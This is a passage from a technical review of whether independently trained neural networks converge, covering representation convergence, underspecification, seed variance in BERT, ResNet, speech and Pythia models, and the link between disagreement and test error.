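Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than can serve ten, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

Adding tasks can determine which information a representation must contain without determining how the representation arranges it. Each added task never enlarges the set of solutions, but the remaining solutions need not share a single geometry. For example, rescaling a neuron and cancelling the change in the next layer leaves every output the same, so the network still solves the same tasks, but an input's nearest neighbours in the representation may change.

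Huh and colleagues' argument from capacity depends on there being one best representation. A larger model is more likely to be able to express something close to it, so two large models should have more similar representations than two small ones. Rescaling is a problem here too, because it produces many equally good representations, and a larger model can express more of them. Huh and colleagues accept that larger models can fit the same data in more ways, so they add a third argument, which is that deep networks tend toward simple fits and larger networks do so more strongly.

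Of the three arguments, only the one from simplicity gives a reason to pick one solution over another that is equally good, so the case for convergence depends mainly on it. It works only if "simple" means the same thing for both networks. That is presumably true of two runs of one recipe, which share an architecture and an optimizer, but it may not be true of an image model and a language model. The argument is therefore stronger for independent runs than for the claim about modalities that Huh and colleagues were defending. Even for independent runs, simplicity can't fully determine what a network learns, since Li and colleagues found features that one run learned and another run of the same recipe did not.

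Huh and colleagues also suggest that networks may converge because researchers share tastes and hardware, and so build similar systems. They don't expect systems with a narrow purpose to converge. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts unrelated to a general representation of the world.

### Information that only one modality carries

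As a candidate for the common representation, Huh and colleagues propose a table of how often things occur together. They imagine a world of distinct events. A camera records each event as one picture and a writer records it as one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best such network makes the inner product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

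PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If events a and b each make up 10% of observations, they would make up 1% of neighbouring pairs by chance. If they actually make up 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. Every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, and the image and text networks end up with the same similarities.

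Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They estimated the PMI of colours from nearby pixels in small photographs, and measured the distances between language models' representations of 20 colour words. The two results roughly matched how colours are arranged in human perception. Colour is a favourable case, since both pictures and words contain information about it.

The proof fails when one modality carries information that the other lacks. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest a weaker hypothesis for such cases, in which the agreement between two models is limited by the information their inputs share and by the models' capacity. In a first test, language and vision models agreed more when the captions were longer, as the weaker hypothesis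 predicts.

Koepke and colleagues took this test further, with captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Image and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement that image models reached with one another. Yet within each category of picture, six language models ranked the pairs almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models therefore have a consistent fine structure, and so do vision models, but the two structures differ. Image and language models agree mostly on the broad categories. Missing detail in the captions cannot easily explain this, because adding more detail had stopped helping.

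Networks that differ only in their random seed don't face this obstacle, because they learn from the same data. Failures to converge across modalities are therefore evidence against the full Platonic hypothesis, but they are weak evidence about whether networks trained from different seeds converge.

### Translating between text models

The evidence for a common geometry is much stronger when both models take text as input. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector and places passages with similar meanings close together. Two such models normally produce incompatible vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into the other's. They trained it on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common.

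The translator maps vectors from either model into a common space and from there into the space of the other model. Its training enforces several conditions at once:

1. A second network, which learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
2. A vector that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
3. Passages that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

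Jha and colleagues tested their translator by translating the vector of a new passage and checking whether the second model's own vector for that passage was the nearest of 8,192 candidates. Across the 20 directions of translation among five models, the correct vector was nearest in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of these directions provide little evidence of convergence because they connect three models built on BERT, an older language model. The vectors of those three already matched 99% to 100% of the time without translation, probably because the models began from the same pretrained weights. In the other 14 directions, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but the translator still reached 82% to 100%. It was trained without information about which vectors belonged together, so it must have found the correspondence from the shape of the two sets of vectors.

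The translator did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the success rate between models with different underlying architectures ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several initializations, so the figures are best-case results rather than typical ones. Even so, this selection could not by itself produce 82% accuracy among 8,192 candidates.

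Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and modality. An embedding model's objective rewards it for putting similar texts together, so some of the shared geometry comes directly from that objective. The result may therefore not carry over to networks trained only to predict correct labels.

### What the shared structure might be

Gröger and colleagues argue that, after correcting for model size, networks share only their local neighbourhoods, not their distances or overall layout. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their model, each input has a short list of attributes that is the same for all networks. A network assigns each attribute a direction and represents an input as the weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus some noise. The directions, weights and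 noise vary from network to network.

Suppose a cat is an animal, furry, a pet and quiet, a dog is an animal, furry, a pet and loud, and a truck is a vehicle, metal, large and loud. If the directions are perpendicular and all the weights are 0.5, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share divided by four. The cat and the dog score 0.75, and the dog and the truck score 0.25. A network with other weights would give other numbers, but as long as no weight is very small, inputs that share many attributes stay close together. Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with little noise and nearly perpendicular directions. Such networks have nearly the same neighbourhoods even if their distances differ.

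The shared list is an assumption of the model, so the proof describes what convergence would be but does not show that it happens. The evidence that it does comes from experiments. Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a small number of active features, and found that these features usually agreed better across models than the original representations did. They also found that language models and text embedding models agree more on common English words than on rare ones. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error is. If the same holds for networks trained repeatedly with one recipe, those networks should differ most on inputs that are rare in the training data.

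*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) holds that models of every modality converge on the semantic structure of language rather than on the statistics of the world. This claim is easier to test, because researchers can compute a language model's representations but cannot observe the statistics of the world directly.

### From similar representations to similar outputs

Klabunde and colleagues caution that similar-looking representations can yield different outputs, and this can happen even when networks have a perfect neighbour score. Suppose two networks both place the five inputs at the angles of network A in the table, so that their score is 1. If the last layer of one labels everything below 25° a pet and the last layer of the other uses a cutoff of 35°, they disagree about the wolf, one of the five inputs. Koepke and colleagues point to two studies from 2025 that found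 the reverse, with networks agreeing in function although their representations did not line up.

Most of the evidence also compares different models rather than repeated runs of one recipe. The models that Huh and colleagues compared differ in architecture, data or objective. One would expect runs that share all three to be at least as similar, and the vision models that Koepke and colleagues tested fit that expectation. Their rankings of distances correlated at about 0.95 within a family and about 0.82 across families. But models of one family are still not repeated runs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed. Li and colleagues did compare repeated runs in 2015, using four networks, but they matched neurons, which is a stricter test than matching neighbours. The trend with capability does not predict how far apart two seeds will end up either, because runs of one recipe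 are about equally capable.

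## The view that training leaves the function underdetermined

On the third view, two equally capable networks may compute different functions, because a test score measures performance only on the kind of input in the test.

### From equal scores to different functions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made the general case. They call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. Their argument rests on four premises:

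1. A standard recipe favours networks that perform well on average on data of the training kind, and the usual test checks nothing else.
2. Many different functions come close to the best possible performance on that data.
3. Those functions can differ considerably on other inputs.
4. Other influences in the recipe, such as the optimizer, are too weak to single out one of these functions, so accidents such as the seed determine which one a run learns.

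It follows that two runs with equal scores may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and that their scores will not reveal it.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infection spreads at a rate β and each person stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

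They also analysed a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. In the limit of very many neurons and examples, two such networks have the same error on data like the training data, yet their functions differ nearly as much as that error allows. For each network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but barely affects the other networks.

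Networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to the seed, so only differences between runs are evidence of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks predict the label in the training data, so every good run should learn to use them and fail when they are missing.

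Any of three findings would count against the claim for a given training recipe. Runs might agree as closely on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Their scores on familiar inputs might predict their scores on unfamiliar ones, which would mean that the runs were not equally good in the first place. Or the spread between runs might be no larger than chance would produce on a finite test. D'Amour and colleagues check for all three.

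The second and third premises are hardly in doubt for networks with more weights than training examples, because such networks can fit the same data in many ways. The fourth is more contentious, and only experiments can settle it. Huh and colleagues' argument from simplicity implies that it is false, because if training strongly favours simple functions, nearly all runs could learn the same one even though others would have scored as well.

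### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs, and on average any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 72%.

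McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so the best and worst runs disagreed on at least half of them.

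McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to a model like BERT. Juneja and colleagues later found that runs that avoid the shortcut lie in a different low-loss region from runs that use it, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). McCoy and colleagues also expected more variation if the pretraining differed between runs. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT, with 340 million weights, from five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely, both between pretraining seeds and among fine-tunings of the same pretrained model.

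The rank correlation between a model's MNLI score and its HANS score was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would not help to find one that does well on HANS. The correlation was higher for some other stress tests, at about 0.4 for text with spelling errors. Scores on different stress tests were also only weakly related to one another, so the runs cannot be ranked from robust to fragile. A run that does well on added negations is hardly more likely than another to do well on swapped subjects and objects.

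### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a different image dataset, 30 times from the same checkpoint. They tested both sets on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The last column of this table is calculated from the accuracies.

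| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy | Disagreement between runs | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 93% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 26% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 73% |

Part of the rise in disagreement on ObjectNet reflects lower accuracy. But disagreement also rises as a share of what independent errors would produce, from 38% to 55% for ResNet-50 and from 25% to 35% for BiT. On these unfamiliar inputs too, the ResNet-50 runs had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but pairs of them disagreed on half the pictures.

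On artificially damaged images, even the accuracy scores diverged. Under heavy pixelation, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, about twenty times its value on clean images. Under extreme brightness it was only 0.3 points, so the spread depends strongly on the kind of damage.

Small differences in accuracy between runs can be due to chance, because the test set is finite. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread in ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was about what one would expect if errors were distributed randomly among the runs, while the spread on ObjectNet was larger. Across ten runs of a skin-condition classifier, the variation looked systematic for one skin type but consistent with chance for another.

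*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measures how much of the variation in test error between runs comes from the limited size of the test set, using 1,000 runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The study estimates that an unlimited test set would cut these figures to 0.21 and 2.08. The limited test set thus accounted for over 90% of the variance between the smaller model's runs, but only about 14% for the larger model.

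### Why averaging several runs helps

Ensembles provide separate evidence that runs learn different functions. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues averaged language models that differed only in their seed, and the ensemble beat a single model.

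Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked why separate training runs make better ensembles than methods that need less computation. Those methods generate variants of one trained network, for example by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random neurons, or sampling from a Gaussian fitted to its weights during the last stretch of training. Their paper, *Deep Ensembles*, compared both kinds of ensemble on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. The variants could be far from the original network in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. Independently trained networks disagreed more at a given accuracy.

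The gap persisted on inputs that the networks had no way to classify correctly. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and measured the average KL divergence between each network's output and the group's mean output. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for checkpoints from a single run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the variants.

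Reordering neurons doesn't change a network's predictions, so it cannot explain these differences. The result therefore rules out the strictest version of the first view, that independent runs find exactly the same solution. But independent runs disagree less than networks with uncorrelated errors would, so they have a lot in common.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still repeats Fort and colleagues' explanation that ensembles succeed because their networks occupy regions "separated by high-loss barriers", and adds that the benefit diminishes beyond about five members. The barriers are the weaker part of this explanation, because reordering neurons can remove much of a barrier. The disagreement in predictions does not depend on whether a barrier exists.

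Fort and colleagues found that different starting weights produced more varied predictions than different data orders, although data order mattered more at higher learning rates. Summers and Dinneen found no such difference with another network and training schedule.

### Seeds in recent speech and language models

In a speech recognition experiment, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted Granite-Speech-2B, which joins a speech encoder to a language model, using 460 hours of clean English speech from LibriSpeech. They ran the training with six different seeds and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong. The six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new clean LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection with a range of accents. The run with the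 lowest error on the LibriSpeech recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

Luck in the choice of test recordings does not explain the spread. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the standard deviation of their measure of unequal treatment across runs barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. The starting weights cannot explain the spread either, because all six runs began from the same ones. The runs could differ only in data order, dropout and small hardware effects. Without dropout, 78% of the spread in the study's main fairness measure remained.

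The experiment covered one family of models in English and trained only the connector between the two parts and a small set of added weights. In a version with a decoder four times as large, three seeds differed by 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. More varied data also reduced the effect of the seed. Ginjala and colleagues compared this effect with that of a design setting that controls how much audio the model packs into each token. The seed caused more variation in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 with 960 hours, which included less clean recordings. Training for three passes through the 460 hours instead of one increased the spread.

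This fits the argument, since broader data rules out more of the functions that would otherwise score equally well. McCoy and colleagues had proposed training on a wider range of phenomena as a remedy. But Ginjala and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the variety of the data and how much from the amount.

Pretraining seeds can matter just as much. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models pretrained with different starting weights and data orders, then fine-tuned on the same task. Only 15 generalized well to out-of-distribution inputs. Pretraining loss explained 17% of the variance in generalization, but only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among those 15, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. Accuracy on in-distribution inputs didn't identify the successful models either.

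The evidence from larger language models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. The models' accuracy varied greatly on several benchmarks, even when only the starting weights changed, but their ability to complete everyday scenarios and predict Wikipedia text was fairly stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which the choice of 1,000 benchmark questions gave a margin of ±3.4 points and the seed caused about twice as much variation. Many differences between recipes were smaller than the variation between seeds.

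Other comparisons found only small differences between independently trained models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights averaged 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% on a range of tasks, although their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, differed by up to 1.6 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations each. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.16.

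These null results are weaker evidence than they appear. The learning score compresses differences near and below chance, where most of the BERT runs scored on HANS. Three seeds can also miss rare outcomes. If 15 of 278 models generalize well, a random sample of three will include none of them about 85% of the time. The results do show that changing the seed usually has little effect on average performance across many ordinary tasks.

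### How much of the input space the disagreement covers

Researchers build stress tests to make models fail, so these tests may exaggerate how much runs differ. Results on HANS give this concern some support. McCoy and colleagues found wide variation in only one of HANS's six categories of examples, where four of the five kinds of sentence had standard deviations between 14 and 18 points. Across the whole dataset, at least 20 of the 30 kinds had standard deviations of 2 points or less.

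Runs that varied little could still be wrong. All 100 scored between 0% and 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers." They had all adopted the same shortcut, as expected when the training data favours it strongly enough. The seed mattered where the data favoured the shortcut less strongly.

But a difficult test alone does not make runs differ, since it could lower all their scores equally, and Common Voice and ObjectNet were not designed to separate one seed from another. Evidence also suggests that the differences exist before any stress test. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared the representations of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models using only ordinary MNLI sentences. Several similarity measures could detect differences that corresponded to the models' performance on HANS. The models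 therefore already processed familiar sentences differently, even though they nearly always gave the same answers.

Disagreement can only be measured on a particular collection of inputs, not over the whole input space, because there is no natural way to weight all possible inputs. Most possible arrays of pixels, for example, are meaningless noise. Disagreement was about 7% for pairs of BERT runs on MNLI, 16% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 51% for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues regard their results as conservative because they mostly changed only the seed, not the other arbitrary choices in the training recipe.

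Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models trained with different seeds converge faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words (such as "the" and "of") than on rare tokens and content words. Average similarity over ordinary text therefore gives little weight to the tokens on which the models differ most.

Those places may still matter to the people who use the model. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, Black speakers had the highest word error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual margin of error for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

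## The view that runs are samples from one stable distribution

The fourth view accepts that runs of one recipe can compute different functions, as the experiments with BERT and speech recognition found. It treats the recipe as fixing a probability distribution over finished models, with each run as one draw. In its strongest form, the view holds that the distribution is regular enough for a few runs to show what the others will be like, and that runs become more alike as models grow and train for longer.

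Any training recipe with random choices defines some distribution, including the recipes that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecified. The view is therefore informative only if the distance between two runs is predictable and outliers are rare. A simple argument supports the first condition. Fehlauer and colleagues note that language models that fitted the true distribution of text perfectly would all be the same model. For imperfect models, the argument gives only an upper limit, since two models' disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Better models have less room to differ, but they could still differ as much as the limit allows. The argument also covers only the kind of inputs on which the models do well.

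### Two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of networks on separate samples of data and found that two networks disagreed on about as many new inputs as each got wrong. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found only slightly less disagreement when both networks saw the same data, although one would expect much less. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and varied settings such as width, depth and batch size. When the two networks differed only in starting weights or data order, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The pattern held even for networks that were wrong more than half the time.

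If two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs, this implies that they disagree on about 3.8% to 5% of inputs. That is roughly halfway between the 0% expected of identical classifiers and the 9.7% expected of classifiers with independent errors.

Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by calibration, which here is a property of a whole group of runs. Take all the pictures that 80% of the runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog". The group is calibrated if 80% of those pictures really are cats, and if the same holds for every other split. The equality then follows in three steps:

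1. Two runs picked at random give different answers to such a picture with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.
2. A run picked at random is wrong with probability 20% if the picture is a cat and 80% if it is a dog. Since 80% of the pictures are cats, its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.
3. For a general split q, both quantities are 2q(1 − q), as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives. They match for every split, so they match over the whole test set.

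The proof extends to any number of classes. The equality holds on average over pairs of runs, not for each pair, and it fails when the runs share mistakes. If only 60% of the pictures in the example are cats, the runs still disagree on 32% of the pictures, but their error rate rises to 44%. In the extreme case, every run gives the same wrong answer, so the disagreement rate is zero. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs came close to this on the passive sentences that all 100 runs got wrong.

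Jiang and colleagues found that their groups of runs were approximately calibrated but could not prove why. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking whether a group is calibrated on a new dataset requires the correct labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. They also found that calibration got worse as the members of a group disagreed more, even on familiar data, so the equality between disagreement and error is least reliable on the inputs where it would be most useful. Their simpler proof shows that the equality doesn't require several runs, because a single model that gives probabilities can satisfy it too.

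Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

The runs trained by Summers and Dinneen, D'Amour and colleagues, and McCoy and colleagues provide another check of the equality. The last column is calculated from the runs' error and disagreement rates.

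| Runs | Test error | Disagreement | Disagreement ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 1.07 |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% | 0.74 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.86% | 0.56% | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ImageNet (shared checkpoint) | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet (shared checkpoint) | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |
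| BERT, MNLI (shared checkpoint) | about 16% | 6.9% | about 0.43 |

The disagreement rate between runs is close to their error rate on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality, but the match is looser elsewhere. Runs with separate starting weights have a disagreement rate at least 0.65 times their error rate. For runs fine-tuned from one checkpoint, the ratio is nearer to half, so they share more of their mistakes. The disagreement rate is still predictable to within a factor of about two and a half across very different tasks, which supports the idea that the training recipe determines how much runs differ.

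The equality gives less support to the claim that runs become more alike as they improve. If the error falls from 5% to 1%, the disagreement rate falls from about 5% to about 1%, but the rate expected from independent errors also falls, from 9.7% to about 2%. The two runs disagree less because they make fewer mistakes, but they still disagree at about half the rate expected from independent errors.

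*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) connects this to variance. If one writes each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, the disagreement rate is the variance across runs, and the test error is half the average squared distance from the correct answer. That squared distance is the sum of the variance and the squared error of the average answer across runs. When disagreement equals test error, variance is therefore half of the total, and the other half is error the runs share.

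### Ten seeds at five sizes

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers have trained many of them from one recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The training program shuffles the documents before cutting the text into fixed-length sequences, so runs with different seeds also trained on differently cut sequences.

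By most aggregate measures, the seed made little difference. Models of the same size generally had consistent accuracy on multiple-choice tests across seeds. The runs also progressed similarly during training. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech or sentiment, from the models' representations. In most cases, the classifiers' scores began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000.

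The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Cohen's kappa on the chosen answers peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. On a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact of untrained models all choosing the same wrong answer. The view predicts this pattern of stable averages and variable individual answers, but underspecification would produce the same pattern on a test that runs pass equally well.

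Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were outliers. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs with spikes in the training loss. Kishino and colleagues excluded two 410-million-weight seeds for such spikes, presumably these. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their size and variance, and used them to fit a model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, never reached the next, and later fell back to an earlier state.

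The weights of the outliers left the usual path long before their test scores dropped. But the states predicted final performance reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which limits their use as an early warning.

These results don't fit the claim that runs become more uniform with scale. Both outliers were at the largest size, 410 million weights. If two outliers fell at random among the 50 runs, the chance of both being at that size would be about 4%. Even without the outliers, the timing of the first three changes of state at that size varied between seeds with a standard deviation of more than 20,000 steps, compared with at most 3,500 at the smaller sizes.

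### How the distance between seeds changes during training

Fehlauer and colleagues used the same models to measure how the distance between seeds changes over training. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and averaged the KL divergence between pairs over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The five include seed 3, one of the two unstable runs at 410 million weights, so the figures for that size may overstate the distance between ordinary runs.

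The divergence went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What the models put out | Distance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Nearly equal probability for every token | Barely changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | The overall frequency of each token, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Predictions that begin to use the context | Rises sharply |
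| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Predictions that use the context more and more | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The second phase is easy to explain, because token frequencies are the simplest thing to learn about text and are the same for every run. In the third phase the runs move apart although the loss of each keeps falling, so every model gets closer to the true distribution of text while getting further from the other models. Apparently there are many ways to start using context, and different runs learn different ones.

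In the fourth phase, which matters most for this view, runs with different seeds became similar again faster in larger models. In the smallest models, the distance between runs mostly levelled off after step 2,000, and the runs ended about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that the smallest models don't converge on a shared solution, and suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. But the trend is based on only five model sizes, and the largest model has only 410 million weights.

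The cause of the reconvergence is uncertain. It begins when the models get better at using earlier text, which is also when induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it then will follow again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that they may stabilize training. However, the learning rate peaks at about the same time, around step 2,000 according to van der Wal and colleagues, and then declines. A falling learning rate reduces the random movement of each run, which could by itself bring the outputs closer together. It can't be the only cause, because the three smallest models had the same learning rates but converged to different degrees.

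Averages over all tokens hide large differences between kinds of token. For the 410-million-weight models, outputs on nouns were about as far apart after training as before, or further, while outputs on verbs moved closer together. Outputs on rare tokens also ended further apart than they began, but untrained models give nearly identical outputs, so this shows only that learning made them differ. Outputs converged strongly on tokens that were very easy for the finished model to predict. For the other tokens, difficulty made little difference.

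For example, the tokens with the smallest divergence included word endings such as "ptions" (0.013) and "oration" (0.053), where the preceding letters leave little choice. Tokens in the middle of the range had a divergence of about 0.41, and the capitalized ending "LEY" had 2.87. Function words are also mostly frequent, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression with token frequency, part of speech and model size together. Frequency still mattered after they accounted for the other two.

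Similar phases appeared in comparisons of the models' preferences between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on BLiMP, a grammar test. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained from different seeds, whose checkpoints start too late to show the first two. The agreement across two kinds of model makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Pythia. The measurements cover only a small sample of English text.

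The slow reconvergence doesn't show up in the kappa scores of van der Wal and colleagues, which stayed near 0.5 for the last 130,000 steps. The two measures can differ because small shifts in probability change KL divergence but affect kappa only when they change the chosen answer. Most of the reconvergence may also happen on tokens that matter little for answering questions. The evidence that seeds grow more alike late in training comes from output probabilities, not from the answers a user would see.

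### Seed spread at 1.3 and 3 billion weights

The results of two studies of larger models seem to conflict. In *Physics of Language Models*, eight runs with 1.3 billion weights differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by up to 8 and 9 on two tests of extracting facts from documents. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the three runs with 3 billion weights differed by only half a point on average over ten tasks.

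Much of this contrast comes from differences in what the studies report. An average over ten tasks varies less between runs than a score on a single task, because ups and downs partly cancel. On individual tasks, the 3-billion-weight runs differed by up to 2 points, and by 8 on the part of BLiMP that tests words like "any" and "ever". The expected gap between the best and worst runs also grows with the number of seeds. For normally distributed scores, it is about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 2.8 for eight.

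| | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 8 | 3 |
| Training text per run | 100 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |
| Tokens per training step | about 197,000 | about 2.1 million |
| Largest gap between seeds on LAMBADA | about 4 points | 1.3 points |
| Standard deviation on LAMBADA | about 1.4 points (estimated from the gap) | 0.7 points |

On the one task that both studies tested in a comparable way, the spread is about twice as large at 1.3 billion weights as at 3 billion, not eight times as large. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because the estimate for the smaller model assumes that the reported 4 points is the gap between the best and worst run, and the standard deviation for the larger model is a rough estimate from only three runs.

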